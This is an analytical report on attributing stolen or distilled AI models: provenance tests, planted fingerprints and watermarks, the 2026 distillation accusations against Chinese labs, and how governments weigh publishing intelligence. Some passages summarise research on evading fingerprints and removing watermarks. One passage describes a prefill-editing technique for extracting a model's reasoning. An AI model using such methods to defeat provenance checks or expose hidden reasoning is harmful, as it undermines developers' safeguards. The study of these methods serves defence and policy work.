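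Comparing weights is probably the most reliable kind of test, but a victim may never get to use it. An intelligence service would keep a stolen model on its own servers, so the victim's government would need a spy or hackers to get a copy. A company that wanted to sell the stolen model's abilities could distil it into a new one, whose weights would show no relation to the original's. For the same reason, comparing weights cannot settle the distillation accusations of 2026, even though several of the accused companies publish their models' weights.

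### Comparing answers

Other tests need only the suspect model's answers. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena gave the same prompts to a suspected copy, its supposed parent and a set of unrelated models, and recorded how each continued the text. If the suspect agreed with the parent much more often than the unrelated models did, they concluded it came from the parent. Across more than 600 models, they found 80–90% of the copies, and 90–95% of the models they flagged were copies.

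But those benchmarks contained many copies. When an investigator searches a long list of foreign models for a single stolen one, a match is less likely to be correct. Suppose a test catches 85% of copies and wrongly flags 2% of unrelated models. Given one copy and 100 unrelated models, it would flag two unrelated ones on average, so a flagged model would have only about a 30% chance of being the copy. The study's largest models were also far smaller than a frontier model.

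A developer that recorded the order in which it used its training texts can run a stronger test. Models remember text from late in their training better than text from early on. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether a suspect model's familiarity with the developer's texts followed that order. Because the order is random, an independent model's familiarity should be unrelated to it. They tested more than 40 models that had been made by training existing models further. In all but six cases, the chance that an independent model would match the order so closely was at most about 1 in 100 million. But the test requires the probability that the suspect model assigns to each text, which many commercial services don't reveal.

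Both methods look for a model built from another's weights. Distillation, which trains a model on another's outputs, leaves fainter traces. *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) found that shared phrases did not reliably identify the source model, while shared grammatical patterns worked better. A copier can obscure these patterns by training on the outputs of several models at once.

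Investigators also have to know which model is answering. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot silently forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as those of its own model, Kimi. Anyone comparing Kimi with Claude at that time might have found a perfect match because both sets of answers came from Claude.

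Sometimes a slip makes testing unnecessary. In March 2026, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor launched a model called Composer 2. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) reports that developers spotted the internal name "kimi-k2p5-rl" in the model's responses, and that a co-founder admitted the company had built it on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

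### Planting markers

A developer can prepare for theft by training its model to answer secret, meaningless strings of characters with other specific strings. An unrelated model would almost never give the right reply, and an investigator only needs to be able to query the suspect model. But the thief controls the service and can filter its inputs and outputs. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Nasery, Contente and colleagues attacked ten recent marking schemes and bypassed all of them while keeping the models useful.

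Another kind of marker, called a watermark, can survive distillation. The developer makes its model slightly favour certain words, too subtly for a reader to notice, and a model trained on the answers picks up the same preference. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, could detect this preference even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked, with less than a one in 100,000 chance of a false alarm. But Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, found two ways to remove it. The copier can paraphrase the answers to remove the watermark before training on them, or cancel out the preference when the finished model writes. The second method took little computing power and preserved what the model had learned. Finding a watermark is therefore strong evidence of copying,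 but a model without one may still be a copy.

### Timing

Dates are the easiest evidence to gather because investigators don't need access to the suspect's model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a distillation campaign by the Chinese developer MiniMax, which Anthropic watched before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic also compared the campaign's timing with MiniMax's public product plans.

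Such coincidences are easy to find when companies release models every few months, and nobody has measured how often they mislead. Anthropic, for example, suspected that the electronics company Xiaomi used a free trial to gather material, noting that most of the copying began just as the trial was ending. But companies end free trials for all sorts of reasons. Dates are more useful for ruling out copying, because a model cannot have learned from one that did not yet exist.

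### Having a model and stealing it

Even a perfect test shows only that the suspect used the stolen model or its answers, not when the break-in happened or who carried it out. A state might have bought the weights from a criminal gang, received them from an ally, copied them from another thief, or downloaded them after a leak.

The same problem has already come up with distillation. According to Anthropic, SenseTime, another Chinese company, trained on conversations with Claude that it had bought from data vendors, which had got them from intermediaries that logged their users' conversations. A test of SenseTime's model might have pointed to Claude, but SenseTime could have got that material without opening any fraudulent accounts. Investigators can also be misled by the accounts themselves. Some accounts in a pool that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because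 the companies were buying access from the same resellers.

The victim in the hypothetical had not released its model, so no customer could have distilled it, and a match would mean that someone had taken either the weights or internal records of its answers. If the company had put a different marker in each stored copy, investigators might be able to tell which data centre the stolen one came from. They would still need payment records, intercepted messages or traces of the break-in to connect that copy to the state now using it.

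### From company complaints to a government advisory

The accusations of 2026 came first from companies and relied mostly on customer records rather than tests of the finished models. In February, OpenAI told a House committee that it had seen evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek" to distil American models, according to Defense One (2026). Google reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

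On 23 February, Anthropic went further and accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed each campaign to a lab with "high confidence". It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers through request metadata (the technical details that accompany each request). In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it cited metadata, infrastructure and timing. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for just over 150,000 exchanges, less than 1% of the total.

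Anthropic's evidence is good if the company described it accurately. A prankster might fake one researcher's details, but would have little reason to pay for millions of requests in that researcher's name. However, outsiders cannot check the match, because Anthropic published totals and described the kinds of evidence it had without releasing the records.

The White House followed on 23 April with a memorandum, NSTM-4, signed by Michael Kratsios, who directs its Office of Science and Technology Policy. Kratsios accused entities "principally based in China" of distilling American models in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns. He described proxy accounts and ways of getting round the models' restrictions, but named no company. He wrote in the memo that the government had information indicating such campaigns, but on social media he wrote that the United States "has evidence", MeriTalk reported.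 Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* called the culprits "China-backed", although Kratsios had written only that they were principally based there. He also acknowledged that the copies "do not replicate the full performance of the original", according to Asia Times.

A day later the State Department reportedly sent Beijing a formal message and told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Anthropic had named the same three companies. If American officials were relying on Anthropic's records, their accusation gave its claim more authority but little new evidence.

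In June Anthropic also accused Alibaba, alleging the "largest known distillation attack" on its models (Uren, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, 2026). It told senators that operators linked to Alibaba had carried out nearly 29 million exchanges with the models between 22 April and 5 June (ThreatCluster, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Largest AI Distillation Attack to Date*, 2026). By September it had counted over 151 million exchanges between May and July.

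The most detailed government accusation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published on 8 September by the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the American agency for civilian cyber defence. The agencies named six companies and listed American models that each allegedly copied from.

| Date in 2026 | Accuser | Companies named | Evidence made public | Wording |
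|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Outline of methods | Evidence "indicative of" attempts |
| 23 February | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Totals, targets, kinds of records | "High confidence" |
| 23 April | White House | None | Outline of methods | Information indicating campaigns |
| June | Anthropic | Alibaba | Totals and dates | Direct accusation |
| 8 September | NSA, CISA and FBI | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.AI | Models copied, skills sought, methods | Direct for the companies, "likely" for government awareness |
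| September | Anthropic | Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.AI (Zhipu), Xiaomi, SenseTime, MiniMax | Totals, techniques, some account numbers | "High confidence" |

The last two lists share five companies but are not identical. The agencies accused StepFun of copying from four Claude models, but Anthropic did not name StepFun in either of its reports. The agencies also listed models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, so they seem to have had sources besides Anthropic's publications. That makes the five companies on both lists somewhat more credible suspects.

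The two accounts are hard to reconcile on one point. NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that Moonshot had extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest public model line, to train Kimi K3. Anthropic described only one distillation case involving Fable or its more powerful Mythos models, and the attempt it then described was by Zhipu, which gave up. The agencies may have known of access through another route, but they did not explain.

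### What the agencies said about Beijing

The agencies stated as fact that the companies had copied American models. They were less certain about the Chinese government's role, writing that the copying took place "likely with Chinese government awareness." On the official American scale, "likely" means a 55–80% chance. The agencies gave no confidence level for this judgment, and they did not claim that officials ordered or paid for the copying.

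They also gave no evidence of that knowledge in their attribution section. It is plausible because companies and newspapers had discussed the practice openly, and Beijing at least knew of the allegation after the State Department's message in April. But that is weak evidence of what officials knew in 2024.

Some of Anthropic's findings are evidence against close state control. Moonshot forwarded conversations to Claude that included surveillance footage from cameras outside Chinese army facilities, uploaded by a user Anthropic judged likely to be affiliated with the army. DeepSeek forwarded the work of engineers building a police system. A government directing these campaigns would hardly have wanted such material sent to an American company, although officials could have known about the distillation without knowing that it exposed this material.

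### The dates in the advisory

The DeepSeek allegation contains a clear error in its dates. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. Three of the twelve were released after that period, and the release of a fourth only just falls within it.

| Model | First released |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 |
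| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

The problem is larger for the original R1. Of the twelve models, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps the one the agencies call "GPT-4 Mini" existed when R1 appeared. OpenAI never released a model with exactly that name.

The most likely explanation is loose drafting. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and released further versions of V3 until December. If the agencies meant the whole V3 family, all twelve models could have contributed, and only the "mid-2025" date is wrong. But the agencies called their document version 1.0, and its DeepSeek section does not mention later model versions or explain the dates.

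The agencies made similar slips elsewhere. They wrote that MiniMax improved its M2 model with help from Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released about three weeks after M2. That is possible only if they meant a later version, such as M2.1. They also listed gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot had copied from, although OpenAI had published its weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them.

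These problems don't suggest that the agencies invented the campaigns, since compiling records from several companies often produces imprecise labels. But the agencies could have checked these dates in an afternoon, and a government accusing another state of theft should expect the accused to check every date.

The agencies' broadest claim, that distillation was the core of the companies' development and "not merely a supplement", is also their least supported. They inferred it from the campaigns' scale and sophistication. They put the total for all six companies at "billions of tokens", whereas DeepSeek's technical report gives 14.8 trillion tokens of initial training for V3 alone. This comparison may understate distillation's effect, because developers later teach reasoning with much smaller sets of examples, and a few hundred thousand good ones can matter a lot. Anthropic reports from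 its own research that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than the labs collected.

Others are less sure how much distillation helps. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy memo that favours sanctions, concedes that a stronger model's answers do not always improve a weaker one and may not help with some important training methods. Just Security judged in the spring that the public record did not show how important distillation was to any particular lab. The September lists of models show what the companies allegedly took, but not how much it improved their products.

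### The replies

Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded the next day by urging the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears", Chan reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). She attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance. She said she had not read the specific reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

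China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and without legal basis, but also described distillation as a common and neutral practice that American companies use too. It threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The ministry seems to have been arguing mainly that nobody had done anything wrong, which does not deny that distillation took place.

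Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, noted on 10 September that neither the foreign ministry nor, as far as was publicly known, any company had addressed the allegations against individual companies. The faulty dates would have been an obvious thing to challenge first. But silence is weak evidence of guilt, because lawyers might advise even an innocent company to say nothing.

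The Fudan University article, published in May, makes a better case. It points out that Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna both learned from OpenAI's models without anyone calling them stolen. It also cites Anthropic's proposed $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. And it argues that distillation could not have produced DeepSeek's improvements in model design, such as more efficient handling of long texts.

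The last argument is partly right, because answers do not reveal a model's internal design. But a company can invent a better design and still train it on copied answers. The article's example of an American company copying a Chinese model is weaker. Cursor's maker built Composer 2 on weights that Moonshot had published for others to use, so it did not need fake accounts. It can be criticised for not disclosing the model's origin at the launch. The charge of double standards also does not address Anthropic's allegation of fraud involving stolen credit cards and false identities, which would be wrong even if distillation were acceptable.

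### What has followed

The accusations had brought few direct penalties by autumn. Zhou (2026) reported on 15 October, in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, that the United States had not put any company on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, over distillation. A bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April would require the government to identify the companies responsible and document any material help from foreign governments. According to Just Security, the bill would also require officials to assess how much each lab depended on distillation, a question the September advisory left open.

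The AI companies acted sooner. Anthropic now makes suspicious customers verify their identity, and Claude summarises its reasoning so that transcripts are less useful for training. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also stopped new accounts from editing the text that precedes Claude's reasoning, a common way of making the model reveal that reasoning. The agencies had suggested going further by subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. That would also require fairly confident attribution, because an innocent customer mistaken for a copier would unknowingly get worse answers.

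Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that in November the Commerce Department restricted sales of AI chips to outside data centres in countries under American arms embargoes and required licences for five more countries. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing abroad. However, Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that distillation could undercut the chip controls, since it lets Chinese developers draw on their American rivals' work. The new rule depends on where a data centre is, so American officials could impose it without proving who had copied which model.

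## Publishing evidence without exposing intelligence sources

Suppose the NSA has recorded two foreign intelligence officers discussing the stolen weights on a phone line they think is secure. The recording could settle whether the officers ordered the theft or bought the files afterwards, which server logs leave open. But if the American government plays it in public, the officers will stop using that line, and the government may never learn where the weights went next.

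Publishing the best evidence usually risks exposing its source. In *Stateless Attribution*, a RAND study that Microsoft paid for, Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues (2017) point out that intercepted communications can reveal what hackers intend as well as what they do. A human source can go back and ask for more information, and an agency that has broken into the hackers' own network can watch them work. All this evidence can show who gave an order because it comes from inside the attacker's organisation, but it also points back to a handful of people or machines. If an agency publishes details of a call between four officers, their service has only four phones to check. A server address from the victim's own logs is much safer to publish, since the thief knows he left it there, but it is much weaker evidence.

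Some of the evidence may also belong to someone else. An allied service that passes on an intercept will normally expect a say in whether anyone publishes it.

### Weighing gain against loss

Before releasing intelligence, an agency weighs the gains from publication against the possible harm to its sources and methods, an exercise known as a gain and loss review. Rid and Buchanan, whose Q Model treats communication as part of attribution, list three gains. Published details make an accusation more credible. They let outsiders correct and extend the analysis, as companies and research institutes did when they each analyzed different parts of Stuxnet. They also help other potential victims, who can block a server once they know its address.

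For the recorded phone call, a review might go like this:

| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| What does the call prove that nothing else does? | The officers ordered the theft in advance |
| What could the thief work out from it? | Which line the NSA is tapping, and perhaps since when |
| What would the agency lose if the thief reacted? | Warning of the next theft, and news of where the copies are |
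| Whose secret is it? | An ally's, if the ally placed the tap |
| Could other evidence show the same thing? | Perhaps bank records, if the payment came before the theft |
| Who needs convincing? | Allies, who could hear a summary in private |

Hackers react to exposure in different ways. The operators of Careto, the program with Spanish slang in its code, dismantled their operation within an hour of Kaspersky's report. APT1's exposed activity stopped for 41 days after Mandiant published its report and stayed below normal until nearly 160 days after publication. Another group moved its servers to Hong Kong and carried on. These reactions can supply new evidence. Rid and Buchanan suggest that a slow shutdown may mean a large bureaucracy had to approve it. The operators of Duqu left recoverable files when they tried to clean up.

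But those reports exposed malware and servers, which are easier to replace than a well-placed wiretap. Rid and Buchanan say officials often keep too much secret. One reason is probably that the intelligence agency bears the loss of a source, while diplomats get most of the benefit from a convincing accusation.

### Sony Pictures

On 24 November 2014, malware crippled the network of Sony Pictures. The hackers published films and executives' emails, and later threatened cinemas that planned to show *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill North Korea's leader. On 19 December the FBI blamed the North Korean government.

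The FBI's *Update in Sony Investigation* gave three grounds for blaming North Korea. The malware resembled programs that North Korean hackers had written before. Internet addresses written into it had been in contact with known North Korean infrastructure. The tools also resembled those from a 2013 attack on South Korean banks and media companies. The FBI said it could not share everything because it had to protect sensitive sources and methods.

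All three grounds rely on comparing the Sony attack with earlier operations, so they can convince only readers who already accept that North Korea was behind those operations. The first and third grounds also may not be independent, since shared code could account for both.

Several specialists were unconvinced, and *Contested public attributions of cyber incidents and the role of academia* (Egloff, 2020) describes the dispute. Robert Graham, a security researcher, called the FBI's evidence "nonsense" in the title of a blog post, and the security writer Bruce Schneier was deeply sceptical. Two doubters offered rival theories from their own companies, which also gave those companies good publicity. Others supported the FBI, including Dmitri Alperovitch of the security company CrowdStrike, which had independently reached the same conclusion.

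James Comey, the FBI's director, responded on 7 January 2015 with evidence he had urged the intelligence agencies to declassify. According to Just Security's *Text of FBI Director’s Remarks*, he wanted to show Americans as much as possible of the "why" and the hackers as little as possible of the "how". The hackers had nearly always hidden behind other servers when they sent threats and posted statements, but several times they had connected directly from addresses that only North Koreans used. Comey added that a team from across the intelligence agencies had looked for other explanations and reached the same conclusion.

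Releasing this was sensible because, by Comey's account, the hackers had noticed their mistake and quickly corrected it, so he was mostly telling them what they already knew. But he did not publish the addresses. Critics answered that hackers can fake their location, and experts said some of the addresses appeared to be in China.

Egloff concludes that the declassified evidence weakened the government's case because it gave commentators something specific to explain away. That may be too harsh, since the best-known critics had published their doubts before Comey spoke, and their continued disbelief doesn't show that his evidence weakened the case. He may instead have released too little for anyone to check.

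Eleven days later, *N.S.A. Breached North Korean Networks Before Sony Attack, Officials Say* (The New York Times, 2015) gave a much better explanation of the government's certainty. Unnamed officials and experts said the NSA had been breaking into North Korean systems since 2010. With help from South Korea and other allies, it had gone through Chinese networks that connect North Korea to the outside world and through connections in Malaysia, and had planted software to track the hackers' computers. The data this software collected was critical in persuading President Obama to accuse North Korea. Outsiders had therefore spent a month arguing over malware similarities while the president relied on evidence they hadn't seen. The sceptics among them were very probably wrong about who did it, though they were right that the published evidence was thin.

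James Lewis, a Washington analyst, told The New York Times that the speed and certainty of the accusation suggested the Americans "had some kind of inside view." North Korean officials could have inferred the same without seeing any documents. An agency that wants to protect a source may therefore have to delay its accusation.

The disclosure also raised the question of why nobody had warned Sony. Two officials said the NSA should have been able to see the first malicious emails in September, but these had not looked unusual. An AI company might ask the same question if its government proved a theft with evidence from inside the thief's network.

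### The 2018 complaint

The fullest public case came in a criminal complaint against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer, which the U.S. Department of Justice filed in June 2018 and later made public. *Criminal Complaint* (Shields, 2018), an FBI agent's affidavit of more than 170 pages, draws on about 100 search warrants for roughly 1,000 email and social media accounts, and on about 85 formal requests to foreign countries. It also draws on victims' computers, outside experts and published research, but does not list an intelligence agency among its sources.

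Shields supplied much of the detail that Comey had left out. He described two blocks of North Korean IP addresses, one registered in Pyongyang and the other registered to a Chinese company but used by North Korea since before it had its own block. That probably explains why some addresses had looked Chinese. He also traced malicious activity to four addresses. By late March 2016, the activity at each had moved to a new address, and the last part of the number had risen by the same amount in all four cases, which is hard to explain unless one organisation had renumbered its machines.

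Park's email accounts linked him to the hacking. He used several accounts in his own name while working for Chosun Expo, a front company for the North Korean government. One was connected to an account under the alias "Kim Hyon Woo". That account shared a computer or registration details with at least three others that the hackers had used against several victims, including Sony and the central bank of Bangladesh.

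This took three and a half years, and some of the evidence came from later crimes. Shields blamed the same group for stealing $81 million from the Bangladeshi bank in 2016 and for WannaCry in 2017. Investigators of a single model theft might have no later crimes to draw on. Shields also said he had included only enough evidence to justify an arrest warrant, not everything he knew. The FBI may have learned from intelligence which accounts to look at, and a list of search warrants would not reveal that.

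### The camera in Moscow

The Americans could decide for themselves what to risk in the Sony case, but the Dutch did not have that choice, according to de Volkskrant's *Dutch agencies provide crucial intel about Russia's interference in US-elections*. In the summer of 2014, hackers from the AIVD, a Dutch intelligence service, got into the network of Cozy Bear, the Russian group also known as APT29, in a university building near Red Square. They also took over a security camera in the corridor outside the group's room, photographed everyone who came in, and compared the faces with those of known Russian spies. From this the AIVD deduced that Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, led the group.

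The photographs linked people at keyboards to a government agency, which forensic evidence can seldom do. But Comey's distinction between the why and the how is useless here, because publishing any of these pictures would also reveal where the camera was.

The access was very useful while it lasted. When the group attacked the State Department in November 2014, the Dutch told the Americans which servers it was using to control its malware, and the Americans cut them off one after another during a 24-hour fight. Dutch hackers later watched the group attack the Democratic Party. Sources told the newspaper that the American agencies' "high confidence" that Russia was responsible came from this access.

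American officials then told reporters that a "western ally" had helped. The Independent noted that the press knew about the camera footage before anyone identified the Dutch. According to de Volkskrant, the officials were eager to prove Russian interference because Donald Trump refused to acknowledge it. Some people in the Dutch services felt betrayed.

The evidence that the leaks caused the loss of the camera is weak. The access lasted between one and two and a half years, so it had ended by about the beginning of 2017. Richard Ledgett, the NSA's deputy director, did not speak publicly about watching the attackers change their methods until that March. Earlier leaks might have alerted the Russians, but the newspaper does not claim this, and notes that even a new firewall can end such access. The better-documented harm is that the Dutch services became much more cautious about sharing intelligence.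 A leak can therefore deprive a government of evidence in its next case, even if the source in the last one had already been lost.

### Ways round the problem

Governments have found several ways to make a case without publishing their most sensitive evidence:

| Way of publishing | Whom it can convince | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Technical indicators | Security researchers | The thief changes servers and tools |
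| Indictment | Lawyers, journalists, open-minded sceptics | Time, and clues to what investigators can obtain |
| Private briefing | Allied governments | The risk of a leak, and the public learns nothing |
| Security company's report | Specialists and the press | Reliance on a company with its own interests |
| Bare assertion | People who already trust the agency | Its reputation, if it is wrong |

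Technical indicators help defenders even if they persuade no one, but they can backfire as proof if an agency chooses them badly. After the intrusions at the Democratic Party, American agencies published a technical report called GRIZZLY STEPPE, and Davis and colleagues note that several experts criticized it.

An indictment carries more weight because prosecutors have to be ready to prove it, even if the defendants never appear. IELR Blog argued that the detail in the Park complaint made the charges credible. But indictments vary widely in how much detail they give. When prosecutors charged five officers of Unit 61398 in 2014, they named six victims and described the stolen data, yet Rid and Buchanan found fewer forensic details there than in Mandiant's report of the year before. The prosecutors implied that they had the rest. To keep an intercept out of court, prosecutors have to prove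 the same fact with records they are willing to show, and such records may not exist.

A government can tell an ally much more in a private briefing than it can publish, and the ally may then say publicly that it agrees. This puts another government's reputation behind the accusation without exposing the source to everyone. But if the ally has seen only a summary, its agreement adds less than it seems to. The Dutch experience also shows the risk of sharing a secret.

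Security companies can often publish first because they have no wiretaps to protect. CrowdStrike blamed two Russian groups for the Democratic Party intrusions on 14 June 2016, and several other companies soon agreed. The American government made its first official accusation almost four months later. According to Egloff, the GRU invented a lone hacker, "Guccifer 2.0", to claim the credit within a day of CrowdStrike's announcement. Companies' independence is also open to question. An investment fund linked to the CIA helped finance FireEye, which traced several attacks to Russia, and critics have accused Kaspersky of overlooking Russian hacking.

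The option that exposes the least intelligence is to name the culprit, or hint at one, without publishing evidence. In October 2012 Leon Panetta, then the American defence secretary, described a destructive attack on Saudi Arabia's state oil company and, a few paragraphs later, mentioned Iran's hacking ambitions. The press took this as an accusation, though Panetta had revealed no evidence and could have denied accusing anyone.

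Egloff thinks such claims can succeed, and cites the Sony, Democratic Party and NotPetya attacks as cases in which governments did not readily offer specific data. But he acknowledges that in the last two, governments could build on technical evidence from companies. A first accusation over stolen weights might have no such support, in which case the accuser's reputation would matter more. Rid and Buchanan observe that the reputation of American and British signals intelligence got an odd boost in 2013, when leaked documents showed how much the agencies could see.

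### How much to disclose

EU Cyber Direct's *Striking the Right Balance* argues that when a government publicly explains each step of an attribution, other states, journalists and security researchers can test its reasoning, and rival explanations spread less easily. Publishing evidence beforehand also makes later sanctions look more legitimate, regardless of what the law requires a government to reveal.

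Jack Goldsmith, a law professor, made the opposite case during the Sony dispute, arguing that once other countries know how the United States traced an attack, they can hide better next time. This affects future victims, who have no say in the decision to publish. A government may also want to stay vague about what it regards as serious, so that a rival can't keep its operations just below the level that would bring a response. Publishing evidence also won't persuade every doubter. Richard Bejtlich, a security specialist, expected committed sceptics in the Sony case to find a new theory whatever the FBI said.

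These objections are much stronger against releasing raw intelligence than against explaining how an agency reached its judgement. EU Cyber Direct recommends a middle course that it calls "reasonable transparency". A government would describe the operation and why it matters, give some support for the attribution, and say which rule or expectation the other state broke. The support could include technical details, references to company reports, the kinds of intelligence involved, or a statement of how likely the attribution is to be correct.

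The word "reasonable" leaves most of the hard decisions to the government, which also has secrets to protect. Still, a government can usually follow parts of the advice, such as stating its confidence or describing the alternatives it rejected, without exposing a wiretap. Rupp and Paulus found that the four governments they studied mentioned evidence slightly more often over time, but still only occasionally.

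Davis and colleagues would go further and set up an independent body, with no governments as members, to investigate major attacks and publish its evidence. They concede that it could not settle cases that depend on secret intelligence. A careful state's theft of an AI model would probably be such a case.

In the hypothetical, the American government could publish the server addresses and any payment records, brief a few allies on the phone call, and keep the recording to itself. It would have more reason for secrecy than it had after the Sony hack, because a stolen model stays useful to the thief for as long as he can run it, whereas the Sony hackers had already published much of what they stole. If the NSA is inside the thief's network, it may be able to see how he is using the weights, or take a copy to compare with the original, but it would lose both chances if he discovered the access.

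### What the victim company would give away

The company also has secrets to protect. Even the number of terabytes stolen is sensitive. Developers often store each weight in two bytes, so a theft of four terabytes would suggest a model with about two trillion weights. Publishing the figure would give that information to rivals other than the thief. File names might reveal how the model is built, and access logs would show which systems hold the weights and who can reach them.

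Egloff notes that victims of hacking often stay quiet, either to avoid embarrassment or to keep the intruder from learning what they know. If outsiders already doubt a company's security, it would have both reasons. The company might prefer to give its logs to the FBI and let the government publish a summary, but outsiders would then have to trust both the company and the government.

Proving that a rival's model is a copy raises a similar difficulty. To compare weights, somebody has to see the original. The company could let a trusted laboratory compare the two models on an isolated machine and publish only how closely they match. If the company had trained the model to give particular replies to secret prompts, revealing those pairs would tell the thief what to filter out. One solution is to train many pairs into the model and publish a hash of each. After a theft, the company could reveal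 two or three pairs for anyone to check against the hashes, and keep the rest secret. It would have to publish the hashes when it trains the model, because hashes published after the theft would not prove that the pairs were there before.

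## The proof required for protests, sanctions, indictments and force

How much the American government has to reveal about a stolen model depends partly on how it plans to respond. An ambassador can protest without showing anyone the logs, but a prosecutor who wants a conviction must present her evidence to a jury. The standard of proof, meaning how strong the evidence must be to justify a decision, varies just as much.

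| Response | Who decides | Standard of proof | Who must see evidence | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic protest or expulsion | Foreign ministry | None | Nobody | Nobody |
| US export blacklist (Entity List) | Committee of officials from four or five departments | Reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts | Nobody outside government, though the notice gives a short reason | The same committee, and courts only in narrow cases |
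| US cyber sanctions | Treasury, after consulting State and Justice | A Treasury "determination", which needs substantial evidence if challenged | A judge, who may see secret evidence alone | Treasury, then federal courts |
| EU cyber sanctions | Member governments, unanimously | A sufficiently solid factual basis | The EU courts, if the target sues | EU courts |
| US indictment | At least 12 members of a grand jury | Probable cause | The grand jury, in secret | The trial court |
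| US conviction | A unanimous jury | Beyond a reasonable doubt | Defendant, jury and usually the public | Appeal courts |
| Countermeasure | The victim state | None written down | Nobody beforehand | An international court, if both states accept its jurisdiction |
| Armed self-defence | The victim state | None written down, though judges have demanded a lot | Nobody beforehand, but the UN Security Council must receive a report of the action | The same, and the Security Council |

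A more damaging response does not always require stronger proof. The US government can blacklist a company and cut it off from American chips on evidence too weak for a criminal conviction.

### Protests and blacklists

No law sets a standard of proof for a diplomatic protest. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations lets a government expel a diplomat "without having to explain its decision". A government can also publicly accuse a foreign company on any evidence it likes. In July 2026 a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3, according to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026). The accusation came about seven weeks before the NSA, CISA and the FBI published their advisory. If the official had been wrong, the main harm would have been to the government's credibility in the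 next case.

The Entity List has a written standard of proof. The Export Administration Regulations allow a listing when there is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a company has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. Officials have to be able to say which facts they relied on, but they don't have to show that the company has already acted against those interests.

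The Commerce Department can blacklist a company because of a risk, as it did in November 2026 with the Singapore company Megaspeed and six others in Southeast Asia. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips to forbidden users. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that Commerce did not say in the rule that any diversion had occurred. Suppliers now need a licence to send these companies anything the regulations cover, and officials will review applications with a presumption of denial.

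In the hypothetical theft, the same committee could list a company on suspicion of running the stolen weights, without finding that the company had received them. A few payments from the company to the owner of the servers might be enough evidence. Getting off the list would then be hard, because the committee can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. Congress has also exempted these decisions from the law that companies ordinarily use to challenge American agencies, so a listed company can do little in court beyond claiming that the government violated the Constitution.

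Meeting the standard does not oblige anyone to act. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reports that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the list, but the administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing. Whatever the panel's reasons for approving each company, the listings did not stall for lack of proof.

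### Sanctions and secret files

Financial sanctions go further than a blacklisting, because they freeze the target's property in the United States and forbid Americans to deal with the target. A 2015 executive order, since amended, lets the Treasury sanction people it "determines" to be responsible for serious hacking from abroad. It also covers foreign companies that use trade secrets for commercial gain when they know the secrets were stolen by hacking. The Treasury could therefore sanction a company for selling access to a stolen model without establishing who broke in. It would still have to establish that the company knew the model was stolen, which could be difficult if the weights had passed through a broker.

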